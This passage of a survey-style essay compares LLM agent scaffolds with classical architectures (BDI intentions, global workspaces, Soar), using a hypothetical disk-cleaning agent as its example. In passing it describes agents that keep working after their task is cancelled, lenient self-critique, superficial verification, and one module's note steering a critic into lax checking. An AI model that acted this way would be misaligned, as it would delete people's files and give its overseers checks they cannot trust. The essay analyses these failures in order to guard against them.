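ChatBDI leaves the most control with the classical program. A mistranslated request can still give the program a wrong goal, but the language model does not directly control whether the program keeps its intentions. NatBDI gives a learned model more control. Its plans have conditions written in controlled English, and a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another determines whether a plan applies. An intention can therefore depend on a learned judgement about wording.

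*The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme for recording which desire an intention fulfils, which beliefs motivated that desire, and when each began and ended. Such a record would help an engineer find out why the disk agent was still working on a cancelled job. The record affects what an agent does through SEMAS, a rule-based platform that converts it into the agent's beliefs and back.

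The agent from the University of Utah shows the division of labour in most detail. Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026), in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, have a language model turn each question into a typed intention. One question asks how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to cover the distance to the Moon at record pace. Slightly shortened, the intention looks like this:

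```
type:       compute_ratio_retrieval_rounding
goal:       calculate the time required ...
satisfied:  ground_belief(final_answer) is known
```

The model then finds or writes a plan with a completion condition for each step. The scaffold runs the steps in order and checks each condition instead of relying on the model's report that the step is complete. Code can check about 90% of the conditions by looking up a named fact. For the rest, the model translates the condition into a logic program or, if that fails, judges directly whether the condition is met.

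The lookup is reliable, but it tests only whether the fact exists. In one run, the agent looked up the speed of light instead of Kipchoge's pace and answered 0.00036, when the correct answer was 17. This still satisfied the condition, because a final answer existed.

The Utah agent's commitment is close to what Rao and Georgeff call blind commitment, with a time limit added. The agent forms the intention once, and the loop continues until the condition is met or the agent runs out of cycles. If a step fails, the agent makes a new plan, but it never checks whether the goal has become impossible or unwanted. That's probably fine for a quiz question, but an agent tidying a shared disk this way would keep going after the team had changed its mind.

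### Does a stored intention bind the next call?

As with the backup rule, a stored record such as "finish the finance folder" binds the disk agent only if code checks each proposed action against it. Fan and Lan write this arrangement as

$$p_t = \text{LLM}(w_t, i_t, q_t), \qquad a_t = G(x_t, p_t)$$

The model receives the working context $w_t$, the intention $i_t$ and any recovery in progress $q_t$, and outputs a proposal $p_t$. A separate governor $G$, which has access to the whole stored state $x_t$, then selects the action $a_t$ that the agent is authorised to take.

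Even then, it matters who can close the record. If the model can call a function `close_intention()` at any time, a distracted agent can close the finance job and start on marketing without breaking any rule. The scaffold could instead accept a closure only when every file has a decision, the folder has become inaccessible, or an authorised person cancels the job. These conditions correspond to success, impossibility and loss of desire in open-minded commitment. The governor still cannot make the model work well inside the finance folder, and a vague condition such as "the folder is tidy" would again leave a model to judge whether it had been met.

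Fan and Lan found no general-purpose system in which an agent can continue, suspend, delegate or abandon an intention and also change its method without changing the goal. Some systems can do part of this. According to Fan and Lan, Cognitive Control Architecture stores the intended course of action as a graph and sends deviations to an adjudicator, while Devil's Advocate revises plans through prompts and has no lasting intention that governs what the agent does next.

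An intention about the future also requires something to start the model again later, because the model does nothing between calls. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines agents that promise later actions, and counts a promise as empty if no possible run of the system would carry it out on time. If the disk agent writes "I'll check the backup again tomorrow" and the system has no way to start it tomorrow, the promise is empty. The study separates this from cases where the agent could have kept its promise but didn't make the necessary call, for instance to a scheduling tool.

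A language model agent can hold an intention in roughly the BDI sense if its scaffold stores the commitment, enforces it and controls when the agent can drop it. Without such a scaffold, newer models often behave as if they held an intention, at least over the 30 steps that Menon and colleagues tested, but no part of the system guarantees that they will keep doing so.

It is much less clear that explicit commitment improves results. NatBDI's developers found that as few as 13 hand-written plans substantially improved on a purely learned policy in a text-based science environment, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of commitment from that of the knowledge in the plans. The Utah agent, running on the small model Qwen3-8B, solved 5 of 53 questions from the first level of GAIA, a test for AI assistants, and 7 when given three attempts and feedback on wrong answers. Lawton and colleagues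 did not run the same model without the BDI loop, and they blame poor web searches and tool choices for most failures, so these scores are weak evidence for or against BDI.

Another part of Mehta and Datta's study comes closest to the experiment that Wray and colleagues asked for. At the third step of each run, Mehta and Datta told the ReAct agent to commit to a reasoning strategy before continuing. To control for the extra text, they also tested a neutral passage of the same length.

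| | Unmodified ReAct | Neutral passage | Instruction to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in number of steps | 0.112 | 0.132 | 0.095 |
| Accuracy | 92.3% | 90.2% | 90.8% |

Runs with the instruction varied 28% less than runs with the neutral passage and 15% less than runs of the unmodified agent, though the second difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy did not improve. The unmodified agent already answered most of these questions correctly, so there was little room to improve, and a sentence in a prompt is a weak form of commitment. Mehta and Datta advise against using the instruction as a general remedy, because it can also reinforce a wrong interpretation.

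## Does building a global workspace make agents use it?

An intention keeps an agent on one job, but if several prompt modules share that job, they also have to share information. Suppose the disk agent has one module that reads the backup log, another that looks for old files and a third that issues delete commands. If the first module finds that the budget spreadsheet has no backup, that finding protects the spreadsheet only if it reaches the delete module and changes what that module does. Global workspace theory describes one way for many specialized processes to share information, and some developers now build agents based on it.

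### The theatre and the blackboard

Baars compared the mind to a theatre. In Shang's (2026) version, from *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs*, working memory is the stage, attention is a spotlight on a small part of it, and the specialised processes are the audience. Contents compete for the spotlight, and according to the theory, the winner becomes conscious by being broadcast to the whole audience.

In one experiment, people counting a basketball team's passes fail to notice a person in a gorilla costume. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) explains that the counting task gives the passes priority, so the gorilla may lose the competition and never reach the processes that would report it.

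Baars took inspiration from an older AI design, the blackboard system, of which Hearsay-II is the classic example. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues present it as both a way to understand speech and a general framework for coordinating independent processes. Hayes-Roth and Lesser describe a version with 15 modules for subjects such as syllables, words and grammar. One module might post on the blackboard the hypothesis that a stretch of sound was a particular syllable, and another might combine several syllables into a word. Erman and Lesser explain in *A Multi-Level Organization for Problem Solving* that the blackboard could hold competing and overlapping partial solutions at once. A scheduler selected the module to run next.

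*Mind the gap* describes Baars's workspace as something like a blackboard with extra constraints, including a threshold of importance that information has to cross. LIDA, a cognitive architecture developed under the computer scientist Stan Franklin, implements these constraints. In each cycle, according to *Cognitive modeling, ecological psychology, and musical improvisation*, LIDA takes in the current situation, broadcasts whatever is salient enough, and then learns or acts. Small special-purpose programs called codelets form coalitions, which compete to have their content broadcast. In a disk agent, a coalition for "the spreadsheet has no backup" might compete with one for "the disk is almost full". The winning coalition's content goes to all the others, whereas modules in Hearsay-II compete for the next turn to run.

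### What a message bus lacks

A message bus is software that delivers messages between components. Fan and Lan say a workspace needs more than that: limited capacity, competition for that capacity, a winner, broadcast of the winning content, and learning, so that the results of a broadcast affect what wins later. A group chat between prompt modules usually has only the broadcast.

Four recent designs meet these conditions to different degrees. Shang's design (April 2026) implements the theatre with prompt modules. *A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents DyLAN, which selects a team of agents for each kind of task. *Cognibit* (2026) describes agents whose modules for emotion, memory and other functions bid for control. Bholani (2026), in *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents*, uses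 ordinary code to run the competition.

| | What competes | What wins | Who receives it | Learning from outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shang's agents | Thoughts from one generator | One thought per cycle | All modules | None |
| DyLAN | Agents | A smaller team | Team members see all of the team's previous answers | A trial run determines the team |
| Cognibit | Content from separate modules | The highest bid, or a coalition if no bid is high enough | All specialist modules | Successful modules gain weight |
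| Bholani's router | Warnings and other signals | The highest priority score | One orchestrator | None in the competition |

Shang's agents repeat a cycle of four phases:

1. An attention module reads the current context and requests up to three items from long-term memory.
2. A generator proposes several thoughts, and a critic scores each from −5 to +5.
3. An arbiter picks one thought, with the scores as advice, and chooses between responding and thinking further.
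4. The scaffold adds the winning thought to working memory and summarises the contents if they have grown too long.

To stop the agent from going round in circles, the scaffold also adjusts the generator's temperature, the setting that makes a model's output more varied:

$$T = T_{\text{base}} + \alpha e^{-\beta H}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the agent's thoughts across topics, which is high when they spread over many topics and zero when they all concern one. Suppose $T_{\text{base}} = 0.7$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 2$. With thoughts spread evenly over four topics, $H = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$ and the temperature is about 0.73. With a single topic, $H = 0$ and the temperature is 1.2. The formula measures variety, not progress, so it would also raise the temperature of an agent that was working steadily through the finance folder.

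Shang writes that modules become active when a broadcast concerns them, but the published algorithm calls the same modules in the same order every cycle. A single generator also writes all the candidates, so a module that reads logs could not submit its own finding as a competing candidate. Fan and Lan note that the selection step is not trained on the results of its choices. Shang provides prompts and code but reports no experiments, so there is no evidence yet that the design works better than a plain loop.

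DyLAN chooses its team of agents through a trial run. The agents rate each other's answers, the system passes these ratings backwards through the conversation to calculate how much each agent contributed, and those that contributed most form the team. During the task, another model call ranks their answers and drops the weaker agents, and the discussion ends once more than two thirds agree. DyLAN solved 82.9% of a set of programming problems, compared with 73.2% for a single model call, but it used about 17 calls per problem.

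However, unlike a workspace, DyLAN selects agents rather than contents. If a backup checker has nothing to add about the first fifty files, DyLAN could drop it before the team reaches the one file without a backup. In LIDA, the same checker could still win a competition after losing the previous fifty.

Letting only one signal win can also be dangerous. In one of Bholani's examples, a customer requests a refund of $15,000. A risk detector with priority 0.95 beats the module that recognises routine requests, at 0.90, so the agent escalates the case. But if the payment provider is also down, the failed-tool signal wins with 0.99, and the router looks for another provider. The risk warning then has no effect unless the system runs the competition again before it pays. The router performed well on its 19 test scenarios, making 9 model calls compared with a ReAct agent's 123. Even so, the disk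 agent's backup rule should stay in a check outside any such competition.

### Three possible answers to one question

All of these assessments rely on descriptions of the designs, and such assessments can go badly wrong. *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* (2026) scores five workspace designs on six markers and gives two of them the top rating on every marker. One of the two was only a proposal in a philosophy paper and had not been built.

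He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, developed a test of what a trained system does with its broadcast. In their main example, a source module stores who holds each object, and a receiver module stores where each person is. Someone asks, "Where is the football?" If the network answers correctly with the channel between the modules intact and fails when the researchers cut it, the channel matters. But the source may have sent the holder's name, which the receiver looked up in its own records, or the finished answer, which the receiver merely passed on. He and Wu call the first recombination and the second relay. Only recombination matches global workspace theory, in which specialised processes use what they receive.

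To tell them apart, the researchers replace the source's message with one from a different input, the donor. In the original input, Jeff is in the room with the football and Bill is at the hospital. In the donor input, Bill is in the kitchen and has the football. The receiver keeps its original records.

| What the receiver does with the donor's message | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores it and answers as before | Room |
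| Relays the donor's answer | Kitchen |
| Combines "Bill" with its own record of where Bill is | Hospital |

If Bill were in the kitchen in both inputs, relay and recombination would both produce "kitchen", and the swap would not distinguish them. He and Wu therefore used only cases with three different answers. They first checked the test on small networks they had built either to relay or to recombine, and it identified the right computation in all 4,096 cases.

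They then trained a tiny language model, with 6.9 million parameters, whose modules could communicate only through a workspace. Two of its four modules can read facts, each from its own memory. The modules exchange messages over four rounds for each word of the answer. In each round, the model mixes their messages according to learned weights and sends the mixture to all of them. The part that produces the answer cannot read the workspace directly. Training rewarded only correct final answers, so the model had to learn what to send and how to use it.

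Four versions of this model correctly answered 98% of new questions that needed both memories. Without the workspace, accuracy on these questions fell by 69 to 78 percentage points, while accuracy on questions that needed one memory fell by at most 2.3. After the swap, the models gave the recombined answer ("hospital" in the example) in 97% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without it. They relayed the donor's answer in 1.0% of cases and kept the original answer in 0.7%.

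He and Wu also found that the message works by changing which record the receiver looks up, from Jeff's to Bill's. When they left the donor's message in place but restored the receiver's original memory queries, the model returned to its original answer in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. When they restored the original message and inserted only the changed queries, the model behaved as it had after the swap, again in 2,047 cases. In a variant with three receivers, which held people's locations, colours and access rights, swapping a single message made all three give their own recombined answers in 84% of cases.

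### Workspaces that models relay through or ignore

Other models with a workspace did not use it this way. He and Wu trained two versions of a model in which the source could read both memories, varying only the training data. For one version, they randomised the receiver's records during training, so that only the source could work out the answer. Both versions answered at least 511 of 512 test questions correctly, failed without the workspace and responded identically to the less careful swap. But in the test with three answers, the version trained on randomised records relayed the donor's answer in 511 of 512 cases, while the other recombined in all 512.

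In another design, one module could read all the records, and the part that produced the answer could also read the workspace. Two trained models of this kind answered every test question correctly. When the researchers removed everything the modules received from the workspace, 2,017 of 2,048 answers were still correct. Messages from a donor did not change any answers. A diagram of this model would accurately show a workspace with competition and broadcast, but it would not be evidence of how the model finds its answers.

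Removing the workspace can also make it look unused when the models do use it. When He and Wu gave two models a second route between the modules, removing the workspace reduced the number of correct answers by only 22 and 6 out of 512. But swapping the message in the workspace changed 76 and 134 answers to the recombined answer, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise. The models therefore used the workspace, even though they could answer nearly as well without it.

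The results provide little evidence about whether competition is useful. The main model blends messages instead of choosing a winner, and a version with fixed, equal weights recombined just as the others did. The experiments also used artificial worlds with only a few people and places. In an ordinary pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, He and Wu swapped the internal representation of a name that the model later looked up in a table. Recombined answers rose from 12 to 71 of 128, a clear effect but much less complete than in the artificial worlds.

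The basic swap should be easier in a language model agent whose modules exchange text, because the scaffold can replace the message. A team could ask which building holds the backup, but not "Is it safe to delete this file?", because a yes-or-no question can't have three different answers. Suppose the log reader knows which disk has each copy, and another module knows which building each disk is in.

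- In the original run, the copy is on disk B in the north building, and disk C is in the south building.
- In the donor run, the copy is on disk C, which is in the east building.

After the swap, "north" would mean that the second module ignored the message, "east" that it relayed a finished answer, and "south" that it combined the message with its own records. Many scaffolds give every module the whole context. Each module then resembles He and Wu's module that could read everything, and may not need the workspace.

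### Could a workspace make an agent conscious?

Because global workspace theory is a theory of consciousness, a team that chooses a workspace for performance may also build something that the theory counts as conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, argue that this would be easy with existing technology. They are concerned with phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences, and not only with access consciousness, which means that information is available for reasoning and action. On their reading of the theory, a system is phenomenally conscious if and only if it meets four conditions:

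1. It has modules that process information in parallel.
2. Their representations compete to pass through a bottleneck into a workspace, and both the modules and the current state of the workspace influence the outcome.
3. The workspace maintains and manipulates these representations, including in ways that make them more coherent.
4. It broadcasts the results back to enough of the modules.

They arrive at this list partly through thought experiments. If a person's working memory grew from seven items to ten thousand, for example, they would presumably remain conscious and be conscious of more. They conclude that a workspace doesn't need a small capacity, although information still has to compete to enter it.

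The characters in the simulated town of Park and colleagues fall short, because everything they perceive goes straight into the memory stream. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose separate modules for perceptions, for beliefs, and for desires and plans. A competition function would periodically select 50 items, perhaps the ten most salient perceptions and the 40 beliefs, desires and plans with the best scores for importance, relevance and recency. Only these could enter the workspace. The changes affect only the scaffold, so the language model would need no further training. (This is the unbuilt proposal that received top ratings for all six markers.)

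One objection is that tiny systems could meet the conditions of global workspace theory. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) notes that two neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace satisfy the theory's functional criteria. *Carving Nature at Its Joints* observes that even the bloodstream could count as a workspace, since it pools signals from many sources and carries them to the body's cells. Another objection is that the theory explains why some information within a person is conscious and other information is not, but may not explain which systems are conscious at all.

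Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are sympathetic to both objections. They reply that each assumes a further condition for consciousness, and that the plausible candidates, such as the capacity to think or act as an agent, would exclude a handful of neurons but probably not language model agents. The reply is reasonable, but it weakens their original claim, because the four conditions are no longer sufficient for consciousness.

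In *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that the theory is right even about people. People may constantly feel their feet in their shoes without attending to them, and that would be experience outside the workspace. Conversely, a speaker's wish to impress colleagues may shape a whole talk without being conscious from moment to moment. Even if the theory held for every vertebrate, he sees no good way to show that it also holds for minds built very differently, such as AI systems.

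He and Wu's results raise a further problem with the fourth condition. It requires a broadcast, but a system could satisfy it even if its modules ignored everything they received. If the theory is about use, as He and Wu argue, then Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's design would also need a test of whether its modules use what they receive. The workspace-like representations that Anthropic's researchers have found inside a language model would need the same test, and He and Wu name them as a natural next target.

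The moral stakes are high if the argument is right, because many philosophers think that a being must be conscious for its wellbeing to matter morally. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents may have wellbeing even without consciousness. *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* recommends precaution for systems that satisfy its markers, though it doesn't treat them as proof of consciousness. It also recommends that developers log what enters the workspace, what the system selects and which actions follow. These logs seem worth keeping even for a team that rejects the theory, because they would help explain an agent's actions, such as deleting a file.

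The agent's descriptions of itself would be weak evidence of whether it uses the workspace. In every cycle, Shang's scaffold inserts a fixed text into the prompt in which the agent calls itself "a thinking mind with genuine curiosity about the world", so it will probably describe an inner life whether or not its modules use the workspace.

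## What breaks when every module is a prompt?

The self-description in Shang's prompts is a recent case of what the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised in 1976 as the "wishful mnemonic", in which a programmer names a procedure after the ability it is supposed to have, then treats the name as evidence of the ability. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his warning that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". He advised calling the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed that it implemented some part of understanding. The essay *Truly Part of You* gives another of his examples, a data structure meant to represent that happiness is a state of mind, which records only that HAPPINESS is a G1073 once the label for "state of mind" is renamed.

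Language model agents often use such names, including Planner, Critic and Monitor. *MIRROR* (2025) describes a prompt module whose instructions include the sentence "I am the subconscious of a unified cognitive AI system". The module must return text under the headings "reasoning", "memory" and "goal", and its "memory" is one to three newly written sentences. Fan and Lan give a bare "Reflection" label their lowest depth score. They contrast such labels with older mechanisms like the second cycle in the MIDCA architecture, which reads the record of the agent's reasoning, diagnoses failures and changes the reasoning method in use. A module called Monitor cannot change the reasoning method in this way if it only writes comments that no code acts on.

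McDermott's renaming test needs some adjustment for prompts. Renaming a procedure in 1976 did not change what the program did, but a prompt module's name is often part of the model's input, so changing "You are a strict critic" to "You are G0034" may well change the output. This makes the name more tempting to trust. For the agent that tidies a shared disk, a better test is to give the Critic twenty proposed deletions, ten of which involve files without a backup, and count how many of those ten it blocks.

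### Typed contents

McDermott also listed as a mistake the belief that everything would work if only modules could communicate in natural language. Paine (2009), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, suspected that far fewer people still made this mistake. Since 2023, natural language has become a common way to connect modules.

The older architectures passed around data in a defined form, such as ACT-R's records and Soar's preferences. *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) describes a language model, seen from the outside, as taking in a string and returning a string, which the next call has to interpret.

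Suppose the disk agent's log reader reports that "the budget spreadsheet is covered by the nightly backup". The report is true in the sense that the spreadsheet is on the list of files to copy. The delete module interprets it to mean that a copy exists, but the nightly job has been failing since Monday.

A required format helps less than it seems to. If the log reader has to return `{"backup": true}`, the scaffold can reject a reply without that field, but `true` could still mean either "scheduled" or "copied". A more specific record leaves less to interpretation:

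```
{"file": "budget.xlsx", "file_disk": "A", "copy_disk": "B",
 "last_edit": "2026-11-28 16:40", "copy_time": "2026-12-01 02:00"}
```

Code can check that the disks differ and that the copy is newer than the last edit. It should also look up the values in the log, because a model can invent a date in the correct format. Waites proposes typed channels between agents, which could prevent connections between modules with incompatible formats. A channel whose type is only "string" would still not specify what the message means.

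### Separation

Prompt modules that share one context lack the boundaries that ACT-R's buffers and Soar's substates provide. Each module reads all the text, and any of that text can influence it as an instruction would, even if nobody intended it to.

For example, the disk agent's Planner might begin a list of twenty deletions with "Backups already verified, quick look only". The Critic reads this note along with the list and may check the deletions less carefully as a result, even though the Planner has no authority over the Critic.

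*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports two failures in teams of forecasting agents. In one, the agents criticised each other's forecasts, and pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. In the other, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. These are individual case studies, so they don't show how common such failures are.

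Giving each module its own context creates a different problem, because a fact told to one module doesn't reach the others. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models lack the "Tell" operation of older knowledge-based systems, which adds a fact to a permanent store for all later queries. If a colleague tells the Planner that the backups have moved to disk D, a log reader with a separate context will keep looking for them on disk B. The scaffold has to save the fact and insert it into the prompt of every module that needs it.

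Whether agents share a context or have separate ones changes which failures are possible. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), failures such as lost conversation history and repeated steps depend on a shared process. They do not arise in the same form when each agent has its own context, but other failures arise only when agents have private information or work for different people.

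### Independence

A critic is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the actor it checks. Suppose 10% of the disk agent's proposed deletions are wrong and the Critic misses 20% of wrong deletions. If the two modules' errors are unrelated, 2% of proposals are wrong and still get through. A similar, equally independent second critic would reduce this to 0.4%.

Now suppose that half of the wrong proposals result from something that all the modules misread in the same way, such as a file called `budget_old.xlsx` that the team still uses. If $e$ is the actor's error rate, $s$ the share of its errors that every critic also makes, $m$ the rate at which a critic misses the others, and $n$ the number of critics, the rate of errors that get through is

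$$e\,[\,s + (1-s)\,m^n\,]$$

With one critic this is 6%, and with two it is 5.2%. Adding more critics cannot reduce it below 5%. Using a different model for the Critic may help, but the same file name can mislead both models. Giving the Critic different evidence, such as the date someone last opened the file, would probably help more.

The risk of shared errors is highest in self-critique, where a model checks its own answer. Results from before 2025 are mixed. *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023) cites experiments in which models planned routes between unconnected rooms but correctly identified the same routes as invalid when asked about them separately. A second call with a narrower question could catch such errors.

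Research from 2024 found that models recognise their own output and rate it above text by people or other models, and that stronger recognition goes with stronger preference. *Our AI Critic Was Going Easy on Us (Research Told Us Why)*, a post by developers who run a team of AI personas, describes this research and attributes their critic's leniency to the bias. The post is anecdotal, but it shows why giving a model a new persona is not enough to make it an independent critic.

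Current reasoning models can draft, check and revise an answer within a single call. They probably correct many of the easy mistakes that a separate critic prompt used to catch. If so, a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones the same model also makes as a critic. In the formula, $e$ falls but $s$ rises, so a separate critic adds less than it used to. A team could check this by collecting wrong proposals from its own model and from others, then comparing what share of each the Critic catches.

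### Determinism and fixed roles

Given the same working memory and rules, Soar makes the same choice, except where its preferences allow a random one. A language model given the same prompt may approve a deletion it rejected earlier. This matters most when the scaffold lets an actor try again after a rejection.

Suppose the Critic correctly rejects a deletion without a backup 90% of the time, and the actor keeps proposing the same deletion in different words. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that the Critic approves at least once in ten rounds is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%, and one approval is enough to lose the file. A Soar rule that prohibits the deletion would block all ten attempts. The scaffold can be nearly as reliable if it stores the first rejection and doesn't ask the Critic again until the evidence about the file changes.

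Prompt modules can also take over each other's jobs. If the Critic replies "Better to delete the whole folder" and the next call treats this as the plan, the Critic's proposal becomes the plan without any review. The scaffold can prevent this by accepting only "approve" or "reject" from the Critic and keeping the explanation in a separate field that has no effect on the action.

In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa and colleagues object more broadly to how developers use roles. They argue that cooperation between language model agents is usually scripted and that many supposed multi-agent systems merely combine answers, for example by majority vote. The agents typically take turns, whereas agents in older multi-agent research could act at the same time and negotiate. Like Dignum and Dignum, they also object to ambiguous messages in natural language. For example,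 "a car is coming" could be information, a warning or a request.

This is a good reason to be careful with the term "multi-agent", but less clearly a reason to make agents more autonomous. La Malfa and colleagues want developers to train models in cooperation and competition. But the disk agent has little need to negotiate with its log reader, and a scripted order makes the agent easier to check.

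### How agent teams fail

The best-known data on these failures come from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. They analysed 150 traces (records of complete runs) with expert annotators and identified 14 types of failure. Annotators agreed closely when they applied this taxonomy (κ = 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). They then used a language model to label 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, with models from the period of GPT-4 and Claude 3.7.

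| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps, ignoring the task's requirements, not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Withholding information, not asking for clarification, acting against the stated reasoning |
| Task verification | 23.5% | Stopping too early, checking incompletely or incorrectly |

These are shares of the failures found, so they don't show how often a run fails. Agents that disobeyed their assigned role accounted for only 1.5% of failures, while incomplete and incorrect checks together accounted for about 17%. This suggests that a Critic checking badly is a much bigger problem than a Critic abandoning its role. Many verifiers were superficial. For a chess program, for instance, they checked that the code compiled but not that it followed the rules of chess.

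Cemri and colleagues also redesigned ChatDev, a simulated software company staffed by language model agents. Clearer role descriptions raised its success rate on programming tasks by 9.4 percentage points, and a workflow with more thorough verification raised it by 15.6 points. The underlying model stayed the same, so the original design caused at least some of the failures.

The exact shares are less reliable than the decimals suggest. A breakdown of 210 traces in the same paper gives different figures. *MAESTRO* (2026) also found that language model judges can disagree about why a run failed, even when they see the same final response and correct answer. Its failed runs often ended without an error signal, so a team that monitors only error messages would miss them.

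The taxonomy also covers only part of what goes wrong in practice. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorts failures from research papers and GitHub projects into 65 types. About 63% of the GitHub cases belong to types with no counterpart among the first taxonomy's 14, although that taxonomy makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents. The GitHub cases come from building and maintaining these systems, so they naturally include problems that don't appear in a collection of task runs.

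No single list of failure types suits every design, either. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) derives failure types from each system's own traces. It found 13 role-specific types in a pipeline with distinct roles and none in a simple solver-verifier pair. *MASIF* (2026) also includes errors from successful runs. For example, the disk agent might misread the backup log but do no harm because a colleague happens to have another copy. A count of failed runs would leave out that error.

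### When separate prompts help

The strongest evidence here for prompt modules comes from the Modular Agentic Planner (MAP), the planner based on the prefrontal cortex that Liu and colleagues cite as a template. Mondal and colleagues first described it in 2023, and a later version appeared in *Nature Communications* as *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*. Each of the six modules is a separate model call with its own instructions and up to three examples, and ordinary code runs this loop:

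1. The TaskDecomposer sets an intermediate goal.
2. The Actor proposes possible actions.
3. The Monitor checks them against the rules and returns invalid ones to the Actor with feedback.
4. The Predictor describes the state that each valid action would lead to, and the Evaluator estimates how many steps would remain.
5. The code searches a few steps ahead in this way and selects the action that leads to the best predicted state.
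6. The Orchestrator judges whether the agent has reached the current goal. If not, the loop returns to step 2.

Mondal and colleagues tested MAP with GPT-4 on routes through connected rooms, a text version of the Tower of Hanoi, two problem sets from the planning benchmark PlanBench, and multi-step reasoning questions. For comparison, they asked GPT-4 directly, gave it worked examples with and without intermediate reasoning, had several copies debate, and used Tree of Thoughts, which searches through possible solutions.

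MAP solved every problem in one of the four route tasks and did at least as well as the baselines in the other three. It solved nearly seven times as many three-disk Tower of Hanoi problems as GPT-4 did when asked directly. It also solved some four-disk problems, while the baselines solved almost none, and it never proposed an invalid move in either version.

The comparisons suggest why MAP worked. The debating copies of GPT-4 also used several model calls, but all had the same job, and they did worse than MAP. Tree of Thoughts, which also uses search, did worse than MAP on the Tower of Hanoi. On PlanBench, MAP outperformed the baselines even without search. Telling GPT-4 how to divide the Tower of Hanoi into subgoals improved its results, but it still did worse than MAP. Mondal and colleagues also ran ablation tests, removing one module at a time, and found that each contributed substantially.

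MAP's modules are text-based and share a model, so they lack most of the properties that the older architectures could rely on. The puzzles make up for much of this because their rules are short and explicit and the prompt contains the complete state. The Monitor can check whether room 4 connects to room 7 by reading the description. The code also gives the Monitor authority by sending invalid actions back. On the shared disk, a Monitor with the same authority would often have to guess, because a file listing doesn't show whether the team will need a spreadsheet next year.

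Searching ahead was also so expensive that Mondal and colleagues left it out on PlanBench and ran the four-disk problems only once. Llama3-70B, a smaller model, did better inside MAP than GPT-4 did with worked examples, so extra model calls can sometimes replace a more expensive model. But current reasoning models can do much of the decomposition and checking themselves, so MAP's gains over GPT-4 may not carry over to them.

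A separate prompt is most likely to help when it asks a narrow question that the model can answer reliably from the material provided but would otherwise skip, and when the scaffold acts on the answer. If code can answer the question, there is usually no reason to ask a model. Liu and colleagues describe agents in which a model writes a program and an interpreter runs it, and report significant gains on mathematical and financial problems.

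For the disk agent, a prompt module is a reasonable way to judge which folders look like finished projects, but checking for a newer copy on another disk is better left to code. Whether a file is safe to delete involves both kinds of question, so the scaffold should split it up before calling any module.

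## Does an agent's written reasoning explain what it does?

If the disk agent deletes the budget spreadsheet, a colleague will want to know why. A language model agent can give a reason when asked, and its plan probably already contains one, but either reason may be false. With the older agents, an engineer could often work out the true reason from a record of the run.

### Asking a symbolic agent "why?"

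Winikoff (2017), in *Debugging Agent Programs with “Why?” Questions*, defines such answers formally for BDI agents, building on an informal proposal by Hindriks (2012), in *Debugging is explaining*. The agents run programs in AgentSpeak, a language in which each plan has a triggering event, a condition and a list of steps. When an event occurs, the agent takes the first plan whose condition holds. A disk agent might have two plans for the same event:

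```
EVENT free_space(file)  IF archive has room       DO archive(file)
EVENT free_space(file)  IF log confirms a backup  DO notify owner; delete(file)
```

In the simplest case, the answer to "why did you do step $S$?" is

$$\text{why}(S) = E \wedge G \wedge \bigwedge_i \neg G_i \wedge \bigwedge_j \text{ok}(S_j)$$

Here $E$ is the event, $G$ is the condition of the plan that contains $S$, the $G_i$ are the conditions of the plans listed before it, and the $S_j$ are the steps that had to succeed before $S$. So the agent deleted the spreadsheet because someone asked it to free up space, the log showed a backup, the archive was full, and it had notified the owner. The engineer can then ask why the agent believed the archive was full, and keep asking why until they reach the original goal.

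These answers are reliable because the program that runs the agent used exactly these conditions to choose the action. Winikoff treats an explanation as an earlier point at which a different choice would have prevented the action. A method of answering is complete if it can find every such point.

The record can be very long, however. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, an explanation system for a simulated fighter pilot that ran on Soar. More than 6,000 rules fired in a typical run. According to Johnson, explanations based on lists of fired rules tend to fail because they contain too much detail about the program and too little about why its designers built it that way. A Soar agent also can't inspect its own rules.

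Debrief therefore works by experiment. It restores the situation in which the pilot made a decision, disconnects the pilot from the flight simulator, and runs the decision again with one fact removed. If the pilot chooses something else, the fact mattered. To explain why the pilot started using its weapons, Debrief needed seven reruns. Two established that the other aircraft was relevant, and five identified which of its properties mattered, such as the fact that it was hostile.

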